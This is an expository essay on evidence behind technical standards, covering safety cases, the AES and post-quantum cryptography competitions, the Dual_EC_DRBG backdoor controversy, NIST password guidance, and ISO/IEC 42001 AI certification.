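The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) examined the evidence for rules for safety-critical software and found very little. Researchers lacked good data on how often software failed, which development methods worked, and whether certification helped. The committee judged some certification schemes "largely ineffective" and others counterproductive. It found "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". It also said that claims of extraordinary reliability based on process alone were unsubstantiated and perhaps irresponsible.

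A National Research Council committee proposed that developers make a dependability case, which safety engineers usually call a safety case. The developer states exactly what the system will do and under what conditions, and uses evidence to persuade an independent assessor. The developer can choose any method but carries the burden of proof. The committee suggested that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as writing it.

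For a radiotherapy machine, the claim might be that no pulse of radiation can exceed a stated dose, whatever the software does. The evidence could include tests of how the shut-off circuit responds to excessive pulses, an analysis showing that no software command can disable it, and records proving that hospitals received the same circuit. The assessor would then need to understand only one small circuit rather than the whole program. The committee favoured simple, independent parts for this reason.

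A safety case can still be wrong. AECL also used its 1983 fault tree to argue that the machine was safe, but the tree left out the most important hazard. A good assessor would have asked about software, but the committee admitted that too few people had the necessary expertise. It said that developers had successfully applied the elements of its approach for more than a decade. But because of the lack of data it had complained about, it could not show that safety cases prevented more accidents than process rules did.

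Process rules also have a good defence. The committee considered a rigorous process essential, because a test result is worthless if the developer cannot show that the tested program is the one in use. Until the FDA insisted, AECL had no plan to check that hospitals received exact copies of its corrected software. One programmer had written the original software over several years with very little documentation, and the company had no system for following up reports of accidents. An auditor could have found all of these problems without being able to measure the software's reliability.

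Process rules may also change how people work. The committee thought that a culture of caution and attention to detail probably explained much of aircraft software's excellent record, and that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guidelines, might come from encouraging that culture. This is plausible, but aviation also has professional accident investigators and cautious customers, so a company in another industry may adopt the paperwork without the culture. Leveson and Turner warned that some firms stop investing in safety once they have met the standard.

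### Where machine learning fits

These standards assume that people write the program and can explain each part of it. A neural network learns millions of numbers from data, and an auditor usually cannot trace a safety requirement to any group of them. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers such systems, though its software tables advise against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above.

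In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that sets no requirements. It places AI components in three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. For medical devices, American and British standards bodies have published guidance called 34971, which keeps the process of ISO 14971 and adds hazards to consider, such as biased training data and doctors who trust the program too much.

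The limits on testing also apply to machine learning, and retraining makes them tighter because each new version starts with no operating history. Suppose a developer retrains a program every month and runs a thousand copies day and night. Each version then accumulates about 720,000 hours of operation before it is replaced. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the developer can claim fewer than one failure in 240,000 hours, which would meet level 1 of IEC 61508 but not level 2.

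## Public competitions and a suspected backdoor in cryptography, 1997 to 2026

A billion hours of operation would not show that a cipher is secure, because somebody could still think of a new attack. NIST faced this problem again in 1997, when it began looking for a successor to DES. In the 1970s it had taken the only suitable design it received and asked NSA to evaluate it. This time it invited anyone to submit a cipher or attack the submissions.

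### How NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST published its requirements in September 1997. A candidate had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and its designers had to waive royalties if it won. They also had to explain their design decisions, which IBM had not been free to do for the S-boxes in DES. NIST would judge candidates first on security, then on speed and memory use across hardware from servers to smart cards, and then on simplicity and flexibility.

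Fifteen candidates met the requirements, and their designers presented them at a conference in California in August 1998. At the conference, six cryptographers, four of whom had entered rival ciphers, worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, that needed about 2^64 chosen messages and as many steps. Nobody could have carried it out in practice, but an attack counted against a cipher if it showed the cipher was weaker than its designers had claimed. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 steps, about 18 billion billion times as many as the attack needed.

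NIST cut the field to five in August 1999. Cryptographers compared the finalists by attacking versions with fewer rounds and counting the rounds left over as a safety margin. By 2000 they could break 7 of the 10 rounds that Rijndael, a Belgian design, used with a 128-bit key, and 9 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. Serpent had the larger margin, but Rijndael was much faster in software and NIST judged its margin adequate. Rijndael won in October 2000 and became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. NSA later approved it for top-secret data, which it had never done for DES.

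The margin has held so far. The best published attack on full AES with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on shortened versions of AES, which the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones and cost about $100,000 to find, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. It does not threaten the full cipher.

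The competition missed one weakness. The contestants had spent most of their effort on the mathematics, and NIST's final report listed table lookups as safe from timing attacks. In 2005 researchers recovered AES keys by measuring how long a computer's table lookups took, which depends on what data is in its fast memory. Programmers could fix this without changing the standard.

### A random number generator with unexplained constants

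Every cipher needs keys that an attacker can't guess, so computers need a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and had never been through a competition. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had already found that its output was slightly biased.

A toy version shows how it could hide a backdoor. The toy has two public constants, 5 and 10, and a secret number *s*, called its state. At each step it outputs the remainder when 5^*s* is divided by 23, then replaces *s* with the remainder when 10^*s* is divided by 23. If *s* is 7, the output is 17 and the new state is 14. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who saw the output could not work back to the state that produced it, and so could not calculate the next state.

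The person who picked the constants may know that 10 is the remainder of 5^3. That person can find the new state by cubing the output, because (5^*s*)^3 equals (5^3)^*s*, which has the same remainder as 10^*s*. The remainder of 17^3 is 14, the new state. The next output is the remainder of 5^14, which is 13, and every later output can be computed the same way.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders. Mathematicians can add such points by a fixed rule, and multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number on an ordinary computer. The standard's two constants were points called P and Q, and NIST published them without saying where they came from. Anyone who knew which multiple of Q gave P could use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict the rest. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the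 attacker would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this in a short conference talk in August 2007. (Ferguson had helped design an AES finalist and break MAGENTA.) They did not accuse anyone of planting a backdoor, and suggested that each user generate a fresh Q at random. The standard allowed users to make their own constants, but conformity assessment for federal certification required the published ones, which were the most suspicious part of the standard.

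NIST left the generator in place for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. *The New York Times* identified this generator as one of the targets. Within days NIST advised against using it, and in 2014 NIST dropped it from the draft of a revised standard. Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

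Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states without qualification that NSA inserted a backdoor. He is probably right, given the leaked documents and the unexplained constants. But the mathematics alone proves only that a backdoor was possible, and nobody has published the number needed to use it.

An outsider can also exploit such a design. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that someone had tampered with its firewall software. An intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator in 2012, and could probably use the new Q to decrypt customers' private traffic.

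An outside panel reviewed NIST's work in 2014. Its members included Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. The panel concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on NSA's expertise. The law required NIST to consult NSA, so the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and to reject NSA's advice when warranted.

### Where the curve seeds came from

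NSA had also supplied numbers for an older and far more widely used standard, a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check who sent a message. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of a competing method had accused NSA of hiding a backdoor in an earlier signature standard too. Such suspicions were harder to dismiss after 2013.

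The standard derived each curve from a seed number by hashing it, which scrambles it in a way that nobody can reverse. NSA could not have picked a curve directly, but it could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that only NSA knew about. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how this might work if NSA had about 2^70 seeds to choose from.

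The NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. He died in early 2023. Later that year, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered a reward to anyone who could find the phrase.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced them with his own program. The seed for P-256, one of the main curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

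This leaves very little room for cheating. If NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 63 million) and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each run, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. Bernstein and Lange's method needs a trillion times as many. The figure of 16 allows for the fact that NSA skipped about half the suitable seeds, for reasons Valsorda could not work out.

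The finding clears NSA of rigging the seeds, but it does not show that elliptic curves are secure, because an honestly chosen curve can still have a weakness that nobody has noticed. NSA could have avoided more than two decades of suspicion by writing down how it made the seeds, or by taking them from the digits of pi.

### The post-quantum competition

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the main methods, including RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built such a computer, but an eavesdropper could record messages now and decrypt them later if someone does. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements.

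NIST accepted 69 candidates and defined their strength by comparison with ciphers and hash functions that cryptographers already understood. At the lowest level, breaking a scheme had to be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key. NIST held six public conferences on the work between April 2018 and September 2025, according to its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017).

Two candidates were broken very late in the competition. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was already a finalist when Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published an attack in February 2022. It recovered the secret key of the smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, advanced to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July two Belgian researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, showed how to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither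 attack needed a quantum computer. The SIKE attack relied on a 1997 theorem that predated SIKE but came from a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers followed.

In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find the grid point nearest to a given position, which is very hard in so many dimensions. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, depends only on hashing. Its signatures are larger and slower to make, but they would remain secure if someone found a way to break the lattice schemes.

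ML-KEM had no such substitute, so in March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup. HQC uses error-correcting codes, which were originally developed to repair damaged messages. The backup was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

### AI attacks in 2026

In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked for 60 hours on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a further signature standard, and found an attack that halved its key strength. The attack cost about $100,000, and no production system used HAWK.

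In November Anthropic sent outside cryptographers results about the published standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of those cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes them efficient, and the attack exploits that pattern.

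The work the new attack requires grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks stays fixed. With logarithms to base 2, that equals 2^((log *n*)^2), so doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64 to 81, times some constant. If the work grew like 2^*n*, the same doubling would square it. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

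ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add blocks instead. The attack is useless at that size, where CIRG puts its cost far above 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest versions, vastly more than older attacks need. But the group expects others to improve the attack soon, and nobody yet knows whether the improvements will affect the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, sees no reason for users to change anything now but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standardized keys.

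*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack for ordinary computers, derived largely with ChatGPT. The attack works in theory on some structured lattice problems, but it outperforms existing methods only at astronomically large problem sizes.

The older methods that lattices are meant to replace may be at greater risk. On 2 December NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had found problems in systems now in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying those systems, and that these did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company has published the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince,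 the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right, the main danger in NIST's curves was an unintended mathematical weakness rather than a backdoor.

### Crypto agility

Crypto agility means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without replacing everything around it. When a web browser connects to a website, for example, the two computers exchange lists of the algorithms they support and pick one they share. A website can add ML-KEM to its list in a software update, and visitors with older browsers can still connect. If a payment terminal has a single algorithm built into its chip, its owner has to replace the whole terminal to change the algorithm.

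To be agile, an organization first has to know where it uses cryptography. In its advisory, NSA asks for an inventory of public-key algorithms and a plan for equipment that nobody can update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). NIST's guide, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), lists the algorithms to abandon and their replacements. An executive order this year moved the federal deadline for finishing the transition from 2035 to 2030.

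Agility also carries risks. If a system keeps old methods available for older customers, an attacker who can tamper with the connection may trick both sides into choosing the weakest one. Researchers showed in 2015 that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys that American export rules had required in the 1990s. Owners therefore have to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones. Replacing an algorithm also doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

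Hybrids help protect messages that an attacker records now to decrypt later. The two computers use two methods to agree on two secrets and mix both into the final key, so an attacker has to break both methods. Google and Cloudflare paired SIKE with an elliptic curve when they tested it on real web traffic in 2019, so that traffic was not exposed when SIKE was broken three years later. But many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which a large quantum computer could break, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the messages. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardize more of them even if they are less efficient.

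### Why rivals found the flaws

The competitions worked largely because everyone agreed on what counted as a break. Designers claimed that breaking their algorithm would take a certain amount of computation, and any attack that took less refuted the claim, even if no computer could run the attack. NIST could then drop a candidate years before criminals or spies could exploit the flaw.

The contestants also had a professional interest in finding flaws in each other's schemes, which benefited the public. Beullens had earlier helped to design LUOV, another signature candidate. NIST eliminated LUOV in 2020 after a team including Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, found an attack on it. Beullens broke Rainbow less than two years later.

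Dual_EC_DRBG was public too, and outsiders found its flaw about a year after publication. But they could only show that somebody might know the secret number, and NIST had no rule that a possible backdoor disqualified a method, so the burden of proof fell on the critics. In a competition, the designers would have had to explain the constants P and Q or lose to one of the three generators that had no such constants.

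Surviving a competition is limited evidence that a scheme is secure. Rainbow and SIKE were among only 15 candidates left in the third round, and researchers broke both after more than four years of public attack. The strength of the evidence depends on who has tried to break a scheme and how hard, but failed attempts usually go unpublished. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which cryptographic systems their models tried and failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

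## Password rules and their reversal, 2003 to 2026

Many systems with strong encryption still let people in with a password, and people often choose passwords that are easy to guess. In December 2003 the White House budget office asked NIST for technical guidance on how federal agencies should check who is logging in over the internet (NIST 2004). Burr, Polk and Dodson (2004) had a draft of *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* ready in January, and NIST published the final version in June as Special Publication 800-63. William Burr, who wrote its password appendix, also wrote NIST's retrospective on DES.

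The guideline limited the chance that an attacker who knew only a username could guess the password during its lifetime. The limit was one in 1,024 at Level 1, the lowest level of security, and one in 16,384 at Level 2. Services that needed more protection had to use something stronger than an ordinary password.

This was a performance criterion, so an agency could meet it with any combination of password length, password rules and limits on failed logins. But to tell whether a combination was good enough, the agency had to know how hard its users' passwords were to guess.

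### Counting bits without data

Appendix A measured this difficulty as entropy, in bits like those of an encryption key. A computer that picks eight characters at random from the 94 on a keyboard can produce 94^8 equally likely passwords. That is about 6.1 × 10^15, or 2^52.4, so each password has about 52.4 bits of entropy.

People don't choose passwords at random. The final version of NIST's guidance, *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, acknowledged that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose under particular rules". System administrators who had such data were reluctant to share it. NIST instead used experiments that the mathematician Claude Shannon had published in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. The first letter was hard to guess, and later ones were easier.

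On that basis, NIST gave the first character of a password 4 bits, each of the next seven 2 bits, the 9th to 20th 1.5 bits each, and any after that 1 bit each. It added 6 bits if a composition rule required capitals and non-letter characters, and up to 6 more if the system rejected passwords found in a large dictionary of common words and passwords. For eight characters, the sums are as follows.

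| Rules | Calculation | Bits | Equally likely passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 7 × 2 | 18 | 262,144 |
| Dictionary check | 18 + 6 | 24 | 16.8 million |
| Dictionary check and composition rule | 18 + 6 + 6 | 30 | 1.07 billion |

The January draft also gave a figure for the composition rule with only a short list of banned passwords, again 24 bits.

An agency could then work out how many wrong guesses to allow. For a password with 30 bits of entropy, the Level 2 limit permits 2^30 ÷ 2^14, or 65,536 guesses. In NIST's example, a system locks an account for 24 hours after six failures and requires a new password every two years. An attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6, or 4,380 guesses before the password changes, which is well within the limit.

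No measurement supported the 6 bits that NIST added for the composition rule. NIST predicted that users would put the capital at the start and the punctuation at the end, or write "$" for "s", and called the benefit "probably modest". Yet adding 6 bits multiplies the attacker's estimated work by 64. Even without the dictionary bonus, "Password1!" scores 27 bits (4 + 14 + 3 + 6), as if it were one of about 134 million equally likely choices.

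An average also doesn't show how weak the weakest passwords are. Suppose one user in 100 chooses "123456" and the others choose at random from a billion possibilities. An attacker needs about 495 million guesses per account on average, but guessing "123456" first opens one account in 100. NIST knew about this problem and, at Level 2, required a check against at least 50,000 common passwords or an equivalent measure, but it still used the average to set the number of guesses.

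### Tests on stolen and expired passwords

The missing data became available when an attacker stole more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and posted them online. In 2010 Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used these passwords to check NIST's estimate in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*. They ranked the passwords in a sample of five million from most to least common, then tried them in that order against a separate sample of one million.

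For passwords of at least eight characters, with no other rules, the 18-bit estimate allows 256 guesses at Level 1. Those guesses matched 6.04 percent of the passwords, about 62 times the permitted share. At Level 2, the estimate allows 16 guesses, which matched 2.19 percent, about 360 times the permitted share.

The Level 2 comparison was harsh, because NIST required a check against common passwords at that level. Weir and colleagues also tested passwords of at least seven characters with the 50,000 most common ones banned. With 256 guesses, the attacker found 0.058 percent of the passwords, still more than nine times the limit. But the ban was very effective. The attacker found fewer passwords in 4,096 guesses with the ban (0.85 percent) than in four guesses without it (0.98 percent).

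The estimate also understated the strength of many passwords. It implied that 65,536 guesses would find every seven-character password, but 50,000 guesses found only about a quarter of the passwords with seven or more characters. An agency relying on the estimate could have rejected many passwords that were safe against online guessing. Weir's team concluded that adjusting the bit values would not fix this, because a few passwords are very common and most are rare. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and replaced entropy with measures suited to an attacker who is content to break into only some accounts.

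Users had responded to composition rules much as NIST predicted. Among passwords that mixed digits with other characters, an attacker could find 11 percent by adding a "1" to the end of each guess. In most passwords with capitals, either every letter was capitalized or only the first. Symbols seemed to help more, since early guesses found far fewer of the passwords that contained one. But RockYou had no single set of rules, so many of the people who used symbols had probably chosen to, and they may have been more careful in general. None of the passwords came from company logins. The study is strong evidence against NIST's estimate, but weaker evidence of how much an employer's composition rule helps.

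Regular password changes were meant to shut out an attacker who already had a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) noted in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* that administrators had required them for more than 25 years without measuring whether they worked. The researchers obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university had made users choose a new password every three months, with at least eight characters including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

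The researchers cracked about 31,000 of the 51,141 passwords. For each of 7,752 accounts, they took an old password and tried small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". In 41 percent of accounts, this produced a later password in an average of under three seconds. That speed assumes an offline attack, in which the attacker can test guesses on their own computer. An attacker limited to a few online attempts could get back into about 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

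The sample left out accounts whose old passwords the researchers could not crack, which probably raised the method's success rate. Even if the method had failed on all of those accounts, it would have worked on about 31 percent of the total. Changing passwords did stop the method in most accounts. However, if passwords change every three months, an attacker who steals one at a random time can use it for about six weeks on average.

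Zhang and colleagues also sorted the accounts into five groups by NIST's entropy estimate. Their most successful method found later passwords in 54 percent of accounts in the weakest group, 22 percent in the next weakest and 40 percent in the strongest. They suggested that people who work hard to think of one good password avoid doing it again. If so, stricter composition rules make regular changes less useful, though they said this needed more tests.

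### Burr's regret and the case for the original

In August 2017 Burr, by then retired, told *The Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret", as Reilly (2017) reported in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*. He said the rules drove people "bananas" and that people still chose bad passwords. According to the technology site Gizmodo, his research had come mostly from a white paper written in the 1980s.

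Burr deserves less blame than some of the coverage gave him. His appendix contains no rule requiring new passwords every 90 days, although Reilly wrote that it recommended this. Its examples use intervals of two and ten years. Agencies had to put services online and needed some way to compare passwords. The appendix presented its method as only a "very rough rule of thumb".

The appendix also did not require capitals and symbols. Its table gives a 16-character password with no other rules 30 bits, the same as an eight-character password that meets both rules. NIST suggested long phrases as an alternative that many people might prefer. An agency could have followed the 2004 text and still adopted much of the advice NIST gave in 2017.

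This is a better reason for publishing an estimate in 2004 than for leaving it unchanged afterwards. NIST issued corrections in September 2004 and April 2006 without revising the estimate. It could have asked volunteers to make up passwords under different rules and then tried to guess those passwords. Robert Morris, the Bell Labs researcher who had criticized DES, and his colleague Ken Thompson had run guessing attacks on the passwords of about 3,000 users in the 1970s, so the method was well known.

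### From "should not" to "shall not"

NIST replaced its password rules in June 2017. The new text largely followed British guidance from 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers. Under the new rules, reproduced on the blog The Wiert Corner (2025), services "SHOULD NOT" impose composition rules or require periodic password changes, but had to force a change if there was evidence of compromise. The revision also required a blocklist of commonly used passwords, according to NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*.

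"Should not" is a recommendation, so a service could keep the old rules and still comply. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in draft in August 2024, changed the wording to "SHALL NOT" for both composition rules and periodic changes, so a service that imposes either no longer complies. The final text still requires a blocklist and a forced change after a compromise. It also sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone, or eight if the user must give a second proof of identity.

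NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 text, explains that studies of stolen passwords found less benefit from composition rules than expected. It also drops the entropy estimate and relies mainly on length. The evidence for the new 15-character minimum is thinner, since the appendix explains why longer passwords are harder to guess but includes no calculation that leads to 15. Weir's team warned in 2010 that people may meet a long minimum by typing a short password two or three times. NIST also acknowledges that length does nothing against an attacker who tricks someone into revealing a password.

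### Where the old rules survived

By 2017 many other organizations had copied the old rules. Weir and colleagues wrote that the guideline had become the basis for many government and company policies, citing a guide to the American health-privacy law and draft instructions for carrying out a presidential security directive. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*, called the guideline the "go-to guide" for federal agencies, universities and large companies.

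NIST's numbers sometimes circulated without its warnings. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) said in its headline that NIST had "some formulas", a confident description of a method based on guesses about English text.

A NIST revision does not change a company's own policy or software settings, and the guideline is voluntary outside the federal government (NIST, 2017). Secure Ideas (2018), a firm that tests clients' security, reported that when it criticized a client's password policy, clients commonly objected either that they were using Microsoft's default complexity rules or that NIST no longer required complex passwords. Clients who made the second objection could end up less secure if they dropped the composition rule without adding the blocklist that NIST required with the change.

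In 2018, Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues observed in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* that regular password changes remained common at universities and government organizations. In 2025, NIST still described composition rules as "commonly used". Neither source gives a count, so it is hard to say how quickly the old rules are disappearing.

Organizations bound by more than one set of rules may now face a direct conflict. Suppose a company signed a contract in 2012 that requires new passwords every 90 days. Under the 2017 text, it could honour the contract and still comply with NIST's guideline. Under the 2025 text, it cannot do both unless its customer agrees to change the contract.

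## ISO management standards for AI, 2017 to 2026

ISO and IEC created a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee began with one working group, on basic concepts, and three study groups, on computing methods, trustworthiness and uses. Its original scope excluded "societal concerns", and at the first meeting the members asked ISO to remove the exclusion.

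In December 2020 ISO listed 6 published standards under the committee's responsibility. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, with 49 countries as full members and over 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

The working group had to agree on vocabulary first. The early draft on terminology contained five definitions of "artificial intelligence", and the group did not settle on one until April 2019. The members were also unsure how to write a test that an AI system could pass or fail, and in October 2019 they asked working groups to study how to express acceptance criteria for AI and how checking an AI system differs from checking ordinary software.

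At the same meeting they set up an advisory group on a management system standard, and that project moved much faster. SC 42 approved it in October 2020 and published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, whereas its overview of how to test AI systems came out only in 2025. The drafters of 42001 could adapt text from the standards for quality and information security, because ISO makes all its management standards share the same chapters and much of the same wording. They also did not need to know how to measure a model's safety.

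### Terms, risks and impacts

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the vocabulary standard, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The definition covers both a spam filter and a chatbot, so it gives an assessor very little guidance on which hazards to look for.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It began as a German proposal in 2018 and adapts ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management with much the same steps as ISO 14971 for medical devices. An annex lists sources of risk relevant to AI, such as opaque models and a high degree of automation. The standard contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified to it.

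ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organization's objectives, which may differ from the interests of the people affected. If a bank's lending model rejects creditworthy applicants from one district, the bank loses a little business, but the applicants may be unable to buy a home. This focus on the organization is one reason ISO's texts did not satisfy the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025) partly addresses this with guidance on assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and society.

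### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these standards that a company can be certified to. The company first decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems, chooses how to treat those risks, and separately assesses the systems' effects on people and society. It must repeat these assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. It also trains staff, keeps records, audits itself, reports the results to management, and corrects any problems it finds.

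Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. The right-hand column gives examples of what an auditor might ask to see.

| Heading | Controls | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy with a review date |
| Internal organization | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | A list of the data, tools and people each system depends on |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | A completed impact assessment |
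| System life cycle | 9 | Test plans, release approvals, logs |
| Data | 5 | Records of where training data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | A plan for telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | A statement of what a system is for |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A contract dividing responsibilities |

Almost all of these are process criteria. The control on testing, for instance, requires the company to define how it will verify and validate a system and what criteria it will use, but does not name a test or set a pass mark.

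A company need not adopt all 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. It identifies the controls it needs to address its own risks, compares them with Annex A to check for omissions, and writes a statement of applicability that lists the chosen controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A retailer that buys a finished chatbot might exclude the controls on acquiring training data because its supplier does that work. An auditor can reject an exclusion that is poorly justified. The standard does not require the company to publish the statement, so a customer who wants to know what the certificate covers has to ask for it.

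ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, bars certifiers from consulting on the systems they certify. The certifier carries out the first audit in two stages, audits again at least once a year, and renews the certificate every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 (July 2025) adds requirements specific to AI, notably on what auditors must know about it. It was published 19 months after 42001, when certifiers had already issued certificates. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from 2026, still lists conformity assessment among the topics that need more scientific work before standardization.

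### A valid certificate and a failed safety test

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company identifies dangerous advice on doses as a risk and decides to release a version only if fewer than 2 percent of its answers to 500 test questions are dangerous. The new version gives 6 dangerous answers (1.2 percent), so a manager approves it. The auditor finds the risk assessment, test plan, results and manager's signature, sees that the company followed up earlier complaints, and recommends certification.

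An outside laboratory then asks the chatbot 2,000 questions, many of which contain misspelled drug names or rephrase a question the chatbot has refused to answer. The chatbot gives dangerous answers to 180 of them, or 9 percent. The company has not necessarily broken any requirement of 42001, though most people would call this a failed safety test. It had a process and followed it, but it chose test questions that were too easy. Even the company's own figure of 1.2 percent should worry its customers, because at 10,000 questions a day it means 120 dangerous answers daily.

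The company's response can affect its certificate. If it records the laboratory's result, investigates the cause and improves its test, it is doing what the standard requires. If it ignores the result, the auditor should report a nonconformity at the next visit, and the certifier can eventually suspend the certificate, though the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

The certificate means that a certifier examined a sample of records, interviewed staff, and found that the company managed AI within the stated scope as the standard requires. It is evidence that somebody is responsible for the chatbot and that there is a way to report problems to that person. It doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong, and a competitor that allowed only one dangerous answer in 10,000 would hold the same certificate.

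Some certificate holders claim much more than this. The technology company Aventra Group announced in October 2026 that its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" months of vendor review, according to a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026). A client could reasonably skip asking whether Aventra has an AI policy, but would be unwise to skip asking how a particular product performed in tests. Customers may well be tempted to skip both questions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check them, and cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards.

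### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Nobody has yet shown whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm from AI. Older management standards have existed long enough for their effects to be studied, and workplace injuries are a useful measure because employers and insurers count them.

The most familiar ISO management standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some that adopted the standard and similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about meeting customers' requirements, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

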